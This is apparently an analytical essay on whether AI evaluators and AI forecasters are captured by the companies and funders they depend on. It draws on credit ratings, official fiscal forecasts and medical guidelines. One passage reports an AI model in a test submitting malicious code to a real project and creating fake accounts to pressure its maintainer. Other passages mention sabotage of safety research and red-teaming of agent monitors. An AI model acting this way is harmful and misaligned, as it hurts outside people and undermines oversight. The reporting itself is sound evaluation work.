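Apollo Research, which looks for "scheming", meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in them. OpenAI likewise says that it never makes payment contingent on results. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator can still consider how its verdict will affect its chances of being hired again.

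In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies at the forefront of building or using them. Some of the developers it evaluates could therefore become its customers, much as auditing firms sold consulting to companies whose accounts they checked. Apollo also now has a financial interest in alarm about AI agents, because fear of scheming agents helps sell monitoring tools. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved a board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, and it plans to add a second such seat when the board grows. The first seat went to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI.

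A team of six from Apollo Research is also working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *About Apollo*, the team will publish two reports and has the right to explain what the reports can and cannot establish.

Government testers need AI companies' cooperation, though not their money. In discussing independent evaluation, AISI stresses both the absence of conflicts of interest and the value of being a "constructive partner" to developers. Those aims conflict when a partner's model fails a test. CAISI probably has more leverage, because the US government has shown that it can restrict a company's models, so a developer might think harder before refusing CAISI than before refusing METR. The government has been a more visible obstacle to CAISI's publishing than developers have, reportedly halting CAISI's public reviews of AI models in June 2026.

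Evaluators and companies also hire from the same small pool. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving came to AISI as a senior scientist after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees know which records to ask for. They may also have friends at their old company or hope to work at an AI company again. It is impossible to tell from these moves alone whether an evaluator became more lenient or stricter.

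### The FrontierMath case

An evaluator can also agree to keep its relationship with a company secret. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by experts. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

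Few people noticed the acknowledgement until a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it in January 2025. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the agreement with OpenAI had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

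Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, less than half of OpenAI's own result. The gap doesn't prove cheating, since the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its version more computing time, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. Epoch's decision to publish the score counts against the idea that it was captured, because an evaluator eager to please its funder would have had little reason to do so.

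After the controversy, Epoch disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them. It also prepared a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had trained on the solutions OpenAI did have should score noticeably higher on those problems than on the held-back ones. But with only 50 held-back problems and a score near 25%, chance would often produce a gap of six or seven points, so this check can detect heavy cheating but not slight cheating.

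### What credit ratings suggest

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower commonly chooses and pays the agency, which can distort ratings. An agency may be lenient to win more business, or the borrower may collect honest opinions from several agencies and use the most favorable.

Suppose three agencies score the same bond without bias, but each makes an independent error with a typical size of 10 points. If the issuer publishes only the highest score, that score will overstate the bond's quality by about 8.5 points on average, even though every agency was honest. With five agencies to choose from, the overstatement rises to almost 12 points.

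*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that tested for leniency in credit ratings. The study compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the money involved. However, the study is observational, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ in other ways.

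Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one credit rating agency. The surveillance team judged packages of debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently sold some ratings that were less accurate than its own staff could have produced.

AI companies could shop for evaluators in the same way. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select, and proposes that a federal body assign the assessors instead. "Entirely" is too strong, since METR has independently tested Chinese models and official testers also do evaluations. But Anthropic did choose METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm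 Accenture as its evaluators, and was in early talks with others. There is no sign that it chose them for leniency, and it says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

The comparison with credit ratings has limits. METR is not paid for its reviews, so the fee that worries critics of rating agencies is absent. Many investors expect a bond to have a rating, whereas an AI company can often release a model without any outside evaluation, and so avoid a harsh evaluator altogether. Researchers can also compare thousands of credit ratings and eventually learn which borrowers defaulted, but far too few evaluations of unreleased AI models have been published for a similar study.

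### Evaluators that publish bad news

Dependence on access does not reliably silence evaluators. In 2026, several published findings that embarrassed the companies they rely on. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published its original review beside a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, so that readers could see what had changed.

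In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in the companion assessment, which still produced the headline finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reported new weaknesses at both companies.

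In both reviews of automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but criticised the company's reasoning or its view of the warning signs. An honest evaluator would write this if the risk really was low, but so might an evaluator that felt free to criticise everything except the conclusion. In May, METR gave independent reasons for agreeing, including its own tests, which lends some support to the first explanation. A published disagreement about whether a model was safe enough to use would be a stronger sign of independence.

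AISI has also published unwelcome results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including two from Anthropic, for a tendency to sabotage safety research. In October 2026, AISI reported worse conduct by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test in July, the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

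This is good evidence that dependence on access doesn't silence evaluators completely, but AISI had reasons to publish that wouldn't apply to most findings. The test had reached people outside the laboratory, so the story might have come out anyway, and AISI had to account for running it with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have cut off its access after the incident. But those tests may have taken place before the October report appeared, so they don't prove that publication carried no penalty.

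On 1 December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It published the result under a blunt title, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The publicity may have been unwelcome to OpenAI, but the company had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI's result supported that rating. Publishing evidence that OpenAI had rated a dangerous model too low would have been a harder test of AISI's independence.

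These publications show that evaluators who need access sometimes report serious problems, and they make it unlikely that companies end cooperation after every unwelcome report. They don't show how often evaluators hold something back. Two published failures could be all that an institute found, or two out of ten. The missing eight might include findings that a company blocked, criticisms that staff decided were not worth a quarrel, and results that a government kept secret. Readers can learn that evidence is missing from a notice of redactions, like the one METR published on its work at Anthropic, but such a notice doesn't cover tests that the evaluator never asked to run.

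## How forecasts lean toward those who commission them

An evaluator's omissions are hard to count, because outsiders don't know what it left out. Economic forecasts are easier to check. A finance ministry publishes a growth forecast, and anyone can later compare it with the outcome. Economists have done this for many governments and found that forecasters tend to err toward the answer their employer would like.

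### Official forecasts of growth and deficits

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments expected healthier budgets and faster growth than they got.

| Years ahead | Average overestimate of the budget balance | Average overestimate of growth |
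|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

The government forecasts Frankel studied were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked. Honest forecasters also make larger errors over longer horizons, but those errors should roughly cancel out. Frankel infers that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. American and British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits. In effect, both governments kept wrongly predicting that their deficits would soon disappear.

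An optimistic forecast is useful to a government because it makes painful measures look unnecessary. In 2001 the White House projected budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to pass long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

Some of the average error may not come from bias. Few forecasters saw the recession of 2008–09 coming, and a government that sincerely plans to cut spending may later fail to do it. But failed spending cuts don't explain why the ministries also overestimated growth. Frankel found that each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget by about half a point, so overestimated growth would account for a little under 0.9 of the 1.5 points of average error at three years.

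Comparing government forecasts with those of other forecasters who faced the same surprises gives better evidence. One study that Frankel reviews found that the Japanese government's growth forecasts made 16 months ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high, and significantly less accurate than private ones. Another found that the White House budget office forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve, neither of which works for the president.

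The direction of the bias depends on what the government wants. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them for a decade after committing to balance the budget, perhaps because a gloomy forecast made the target easier to meet. Countries that use the euro had the opposite incentive. The Stability and Growth Pact, which was meant to discipline spending, limits their deficits to 3% of GDP, so their finance ministries had a reason to forecast deficits below that level. Frankel found that their forecasts were even more optimistic than those of other countries. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries forecast that their deficits would fall below the limit, even while running deficits above it.

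These records establish bias more firmly than most evidence on advisers does, but they don't show how the bias arose. A minister may have ordered a more favorable forecast, or officials may have come to believe that one was accurate.

### Independent forecasters

In 2000 Chile moved part of its official forecasting from politicians to independent expert panels. The panels now estimate the long-run trends that determine whether the government may treat a deficit as a temporary effect of the business cycle. Frankel credits this arrangement with keeping Chile's official forecasts from being too optimistic, even during booms. Its one-year growth forecasts were 0.8 points too low on average.

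But Chile is only one country, and it exports commodities. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa do too, and their budget forecasts were also too pessimistic on average. Rising commodity prices can make any forecaster in such a country look cautious, so Chile's panels may deserve only part of the credit. The Congressional Budget Office's better record is also indirect evidence that independence helps, because the office differs from the White House's forecasters in more than whom it answers to.

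Britain gave responsibility for its official forecasts to an independent Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010. Frankel's paper appeared the next year, too soon to tell whether the change had removed the optimism in three-year forecasts.

### The IMF and its members

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts its member countries' economies and does not have to defend their budgets. In *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008) still found bias in its forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts as their elections approached. The United States is the IMF's largest shareholder, and a low inflation forecast is welcome to a government seeking re-election.

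The IMF also forecast lower inflation for countries with large outstanding IMF loans. Dreher and colleagues call this "defensive forecasting". A lender that predicts trouble for a big borrower casts doubt on its own decision to lend.

The second finding may have a more innocent explanation, since a borrower usually promises the IMF to bring inflation down and the staff may assume it will. The link with elections is harder to explain away, because a country's general friendliness with Washington doesn't change with the electoral calendar. Still, the study is observational, and the motive is an inference from the pattern.

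### What scoring can and cannot deter

Forecasters may skew their forecasts to please a sponsor, stay close to the consensus to protect their reputations, or make dramatic predictions to win attention. Scoring forecasts publicly and promptly weakens all three motives, though not equally.

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening. The table shows the average score that different stated probabilities would receive if that belief is right.

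| Reported probability | Expected score | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.0900 | none |
| 5% | 0.0925 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.1600 |
| 95% | 0.8125 | 0.7225 |

Under the Brier score, distorting a forecast adds the square of the distortion to the expected penalty, so honesty always gives the best expected score. But a forecaster who reports a 10% risk as 5% to please a sponsor adds only 0.0025. The distortion is also hard to detect. If the forecaster did this on 140 separate questions, about 14 of the events would happen where the forecasts implied seven, and chance alone often moves such a count by three or four. Frankel could find a lean in official forecasts because he pooled many countries and years, but a government with one adviser and a dozen resolved forecasts would have too little data to find one.

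Dramatic predictions work for forecasters because the public remembers hits and forgets misses. If twenty commentators each confidently predict a different, independent event with a 5% chance of happening, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be right, and that person will get the interviews. A complete public record would show the failed predictions too, and under the Brier score, a confident call on an unlikely event is the mistake with the largest penalty in the table. This protection fails when the forecaster picks a date decades away, because they get attention now and would be retired before any penalty arrived.

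A subtler bias is herding, in which forecasters move their published estimates toward the consensus because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else. Suppose ten forecasters each publish a figure halfway between their own estimate and last year's consensus. The published average will move only half as far as their real opinions have, and the spread between them will be half as wide. A minister would see more agreement and less change than there really was. Scoring forecasts for accuracy helps, because a forecaster who hides good private information scores worse on average. Some movement toward the crowd is still good practice, since the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones. A contest that rewards only the winner can also push forecasters away from the consensus, because they can't finish first by repeating what the others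 said.

### Two surveys about the future of AI

Forecasts about advanced AI get little of this discipline, and published figures differ widely. Two surveys from 2026 seem to show a gap of decades between independent forecasters and people who work at an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's latest long-range results appeared in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In October, Anthropic published its own surveys, which Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI expectations gap*.

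| | Forecasting Research Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | April–May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Respondents | AI experts and superforecasters | 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff |
| Milestone | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery |
| Question | In what year, if it happens before 2100? | By 2030? |
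| Result | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Yes: 39% of adults, 91% of responding staff |

The institute's milestone is much broader than Anthropic's. It requires AI to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. One brilliant result in chemistry would meet Anthropic's standard but not the institute's, so someone could consistently expect such a result by 2030 and the institute's milestone in 2050.

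The numbers also measure different things. The 91% is a share of staff, not a probability, and it could be 100% even if every member of staff thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 only slightly more likely than not. The institute's 2050 is a median year that applies only if the milestone is reached this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, the institute's two figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s, though medians for separate questions don't combine exactly. The institute also asked when most of its panellists would agree that such AI exists, which may be later than when it first exists.

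Even within Anthropic's surveys, conditions differed between the two groups. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), notes that the public answered through an opt-in online panel, while the staff answered an internal company poll. Only the public could reply "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% who did, depending on the question. Counting them as not expecting the discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the polling firm repeated the survey in September, the figure was 44%. None of this is nearly enough to close a gap of about 50 points.

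Part of the gap probably comes from who answered. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job building it, so the staff may have been optimistic before they arrived. Selection affects the institute's panel too. Its superforecasters proved themselves mainly on geopolitical questions, where it is often wise to predict little change, and this habit may make their forecasts less accurate in a field that moves fast.

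Staff also know things that outsiders don't. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said that it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less. People who see this every day have a reason to expect more from AI. Yet the staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the disagreement is mostly about how quickly it will improve. Staff may have evidence about that from unreleased models, or may be more confident that recent progress will continue.

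Anthropic is now a $1 trillion public company, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Employees who own shares also have a financial conflict of interest, because they gain if investors expect great things from AI. But the survey contains a small sign that they were not just promoting the product. Staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found this link about as strong among staff as among the public. Employees trying to make AI look attractive would have had reason to play it down.

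An AI company sometimes benefits from low estimates of what AI can do. Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk, which METR criticised in May, depended partly on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that this judgement relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The convenient answer for the company was that AI could not yet do the job. Testing whether Anthropic's staff lean toward their employer's interest would therefore require checking their answers both where high estimates help the company and where low ones do. Staff who were simply enthusiastic about AI would tend to overestimate it in both cases, which would help the company only in the first.

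The surveys can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require asking the same question of people who share only some of the staff's characteristics, such as academics who have access to the same models but own no stock in the company.

### Who pays for AI forecasting

Much of the money for independent AI forecasting comes from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It recommended two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute worth $10.08 million over three years (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). It added $1.071 million, under its programme on risks from advanced AI, to set up the panel of AI experts (*Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

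Smaller sums went to others in the field. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of the grant record, lists $345,000 for the research group AI Impacts to survey experts. The same site's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists a $121,124 contract for a contest that the forecasting company Hypermind ran with Metaculus, a prediction website. *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* lists $356,000 for a firm to study how to generate forecasting questions automatically. A government that compares several of these groups' forecasts may therefore have fewer independent sources than it thinks.

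If this funder wanted alarming forecasts, the institute has served it poorly. A median of 2050 would not help convince ministers that the matter is urgent, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* used the panel's results to argue that the average expert disagrees with Silicon Valley's rapid timeline. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But the funder may want reliable forecasts more than alarming ones, in which case we can learn little from these results about how the institute would treat an answer the funder disliked. The grants most plainly affect what the institute studies, since it works on existential risk and AI partly because somebody pays for that work.

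In February 2026 the institute published a survey asking when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company that manages the pool of superforecasters, objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers and that the institute's blog post left out nuances in the full report. Good Judgment has a stake too, because its reputation depends on human forecasters remaining valuable.

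The institute had earlier misreported what panellists' answers meant on a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The question asked them to predict a later judgement by the panel, and it offered no option outside the three scenarios. To its credit, the institute publicly corrected both its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader spotted the error. Such choices in question design and reporting can skew a headline result without any respondent changing their mind, and a client who reads only the headline won't notice.

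Changes in a forecast over time can also mislead. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that an average may move only because different people are answering. The institute addressed this by tracking 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. Their expectations of AI's importance to society in 2040 still rose, by an average of 0.20 points among the experts and 0.39 among the superforecasters on a ten-point scale.

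Individual forecasters' estimates can also be tracked over time. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers associated with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. An audience drawn by a dramatic story would probably not have wanted the first revision. That revision would be expected of people who follow the evidence, though it doesn't show that their estimates are right.

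### AI forecasts that have come due

The largest scored record comes from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted events about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

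| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent ones would be, because all four came from underestimating how fast language models would improve. But they are evidence against the idea that people who study AI risk always exaggerate what AI will do, since the experts also expected too little, though they were closer than the superforecasters.

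Forecasters in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction on clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. A client therefore cannot correct for specialists' enthusiasm simply by discounting their forecasts.

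The institute's panel may have underestimated AI again in 2026. In spring, the institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

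Some company leaders have erred the other way. According to Gizmodo, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the best result on METR's test was only 1.5 hours, so his date was too early, at least if intelligence includes completing long tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", and that deadline has not passed. Both men run companies that benefit from such expectations, but a few remarks by prominent people are not a full record of their predictions.

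Forecasters' records in the tournament give a government little help in choosing whom to believe about catastrophe. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

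## How to tell capture from honest agreement

A funder who backs advisers because they are right looks much like one who buys conclusions, at least from outside. Suppose a foundation believes that AI models will soon help amateurs make biological weapons, and it funds a laboratory whose reports agree. The laboratory may have drifted toward the foundation's view, the foundation may have chosen the laboratory because it already held that view, or both may have drawn the right conclusion from good evidence. The list of grants would be the same in each case.

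Scholars of regulation face the same difficulty. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, point out that several generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions correlate with an industry's wishes. Few could show that the correlation reflected capture rather than, for example, a policy that suited both the industry and the public.

An adviser's tie to a funder is therefore a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't refute the finding. Doctors sometimes treat such a tie as almost a refutation. Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) describes a randomised study in which physicians were less willing to believe and act on a trial if industry had paid for it, even when the trial was large and well designed. The researchers thought rigour should matter more than funding. The physicians had some reason for caution, because the usual checks on a trial's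 methods don't explain why sponsored trials favour the sponsor so often. But a doctor who ignores a sound trial because of who paid for it loses evidence that could help a patient.

### How far to discount a finding

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a class of AI models poses a high risk. An independent adviser warns of high risk 80% of the time when the risk is high and 20% of the time when it is low. A warning is four times as likely when the risk is high, so it multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 1. After a warning, the minister should think the chance is 50%.

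Now suppose the adviser's funder prefers warnings, and half of such advisers would warn whatever the facts. The probability of a warning is then 0.9 if the risk is high (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.6 if it is low (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). A warning multiplies the odds of high risk by only 1.5, so the minister's estimate should rise from 20% to about 27%.

Reassurance from the same group is as strong a signal as reassurance from an independent adviser, because only the honest half ever gives it. Its probability is 0.4 if the risk is low and 0.1 if the risk is high, so it shifts the odds by a factor of 4 toward low risk. If the funder prefers reassurance instead, reassurance shifts the odds toward low risk by a factor of only 1.5, while a warning shifts them toward high risk by a factor of 4.

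| Adviser | Chance of high risk after a warning | Chance of high risk after reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 6% |
| Half would warn regardless | 27% | 6% |
| Half would reassure regardless | 50% | 14% |

In this example, a tie never turns a warning into evidence of safety. Even if 90% of advisers would warn regardless, a warning would still raise the odds slightly. A minister who lowers the estimate below 20% after learning that a safety foundation paid for the warning has overcorrected.

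The assumption that half the advisers have a fixed answer is only an illustration, but medicine gives a rough idea of a realistic share. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on whether financial ties go with favourable advice about drugs and devices. The British Medical Journal version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, covers 21 studies. Favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely where there were financial ties (margin of error 1.09 to 1.44).

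If advisers without ties would recommend a product half the time, those with ties would do so 63% of the time. That would happen if about a quarter of them recommended it regardless. In that case, the warning in the example would multiply the odds by about 2 instead of 4. The right discount could be smaller, because Nejstgaard and colleagues stress that advisers with ties may also differ from those without ties in other ways. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.69 for clinical guidelines alone, so the data are compatible with no effect.

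Advisers with a fixed answer may be sincere people whom the funder chose because no evidence would change their minds. A minister should also discount advice from people who do follow the evidence if the funder heard their answers before choosing them. Suppose a funder consults ten independent advisers, each with a 20% chance of warning when the risk is low, and promotes one who warns. At least one of the ten will warn 89% of the time when the risk is low, so the promoted warning multiplies the odds of high risk by only about 1.1. A minister who could see all ten answers would not need to discount any of them.

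All of this concerns how far to trust an adviser's word. If outsiders can rerun the adviser's test and get the same result, they can trust that result regardless of who funded it, although the funder may still have influenced which tests the adviser ran.

### Five tests

How much to discount advice from advisers with a given tie depends on how often they would have reported something else if the facts had been different. Five tests help estimate this, though each can mislead.

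| Test | Data needed | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Did conclusions change after the money or the appointment? | Dated statements from before and after, and the same from similar advisers who received nothing | New evidence arrived at the same time |
| Do advisers with the same evidence but different backers disagree? | Several advisers' answers to one question, and the names of their backers | Backers chose people who already disagreed |
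| Do errors lean one way? | Many predictions with known outcomes | One surprise caused all the errors |
| Does the adviser publish unwelcome results? | A list of studies, made before anyone knew the results | Publication would help an attacker |
| Does the standard of proof depend on the answer? | Rules for judging evidence, written in advance, and reviewers' comments on drafts | The two possible mistakes differ in cost |

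The study of companies' donations and non-profits' comments on federal rules is a before-and-after test. Such a test needs a comparison group even more in AI than in most fields, because the evidence changes so fast. A think tank that grew more worried between 2022 and 2026 may have been pleasing a new donor, or it may have noticed how much the models had improved. If similar think tanks without the donor grew just as worried, the donor is probably not the reason. A steady opinion doesn't rule out capture, since the money may have kept the adviser from changing its mind when the evidence called for it.

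Tobacco research allows a comparison of advisers with different backers. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. The odds of concluding that passive smoking was harmless were 88 times as high for authors with tobacco ties as for others, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. All the authors could read the same published studies, but very few reviewed them systematically, so they had plenty of room to choose which ones to stress. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so their readers could not have made this comparison.

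Advisers with different backers may not read the same research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the scientific papers that American congressional committees and think tanks rely on. Only 5% of those papers were cited by both political sides. A government can avoid this problem by giving two advisers the same file, as the experimenters did with the forensic psychologists. The experimenters also assigned the backers at random, and doing the same here would rule out a selection effect.

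Testing whether errors lean one way requires many predictions whose outcomes are known. These exist for official budget forecasts but not yet for AI risk. Several errors with the same cause should count as roughly one error.

The test needs a record of unpublished studies as well as published unwelcome results, which are easier to observe. In a chapter on the tobacco industry, the European Environment Agency lists suppressing unfavourable research and changing the standards for scientific research among the industry's main strategies.

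A shifting standard of proof can be hard to notice because each decision looks like ordinary caution. One way to check is to take an adviser's report, imagine equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion, and ask whether the adviser would have accepted it. Governments may reasonably act on weaker evidence when a mistake in one direction would be far worse. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster, a minister may be right to restrict a model. But the adviser should still report 10% and let the minister decide how much caution it justifies.

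None of these tests requires proof that anyone applied pressure. The inquiries into Iraq and their critics could not settle whether anyone had.

### Two studies of industry influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, mainly from universities, think tanks and government. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy such as lobbying (13) and influence over academics (10).

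The interviews are useful evidence of how influence works. A former congressional staffer who had watched lobbying firsthand described a selection effect in which companies don't have to pay anyone to change their mind, because they can back people whose sincere beliefs already suit them.

The counts are poor evidence of how much influence companies have. Wei and colleagues chose experts partly for convenience and showed them a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the table may have prompted some answers. They also limited the study to harmful influence by companies, so it can't show whether other groups have as much influence, or how often companies' advice helps. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. Together they named 14 goals for regulation, so they had no common measure of the public interest to judge capture against.

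Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. They counted 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in 100 news stories and sorted them into 27 types. They drew up these types from earlier research and weekly discussions among seven experts, then refined them as they read the stories.

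The team's choice of stories strongly affected what it found. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had deliberately built around capture and shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found lobbying in 40% of the forum stories and 3% of the Reuters reports, and officials moving between government and industry in 24% and 5%, respectively.

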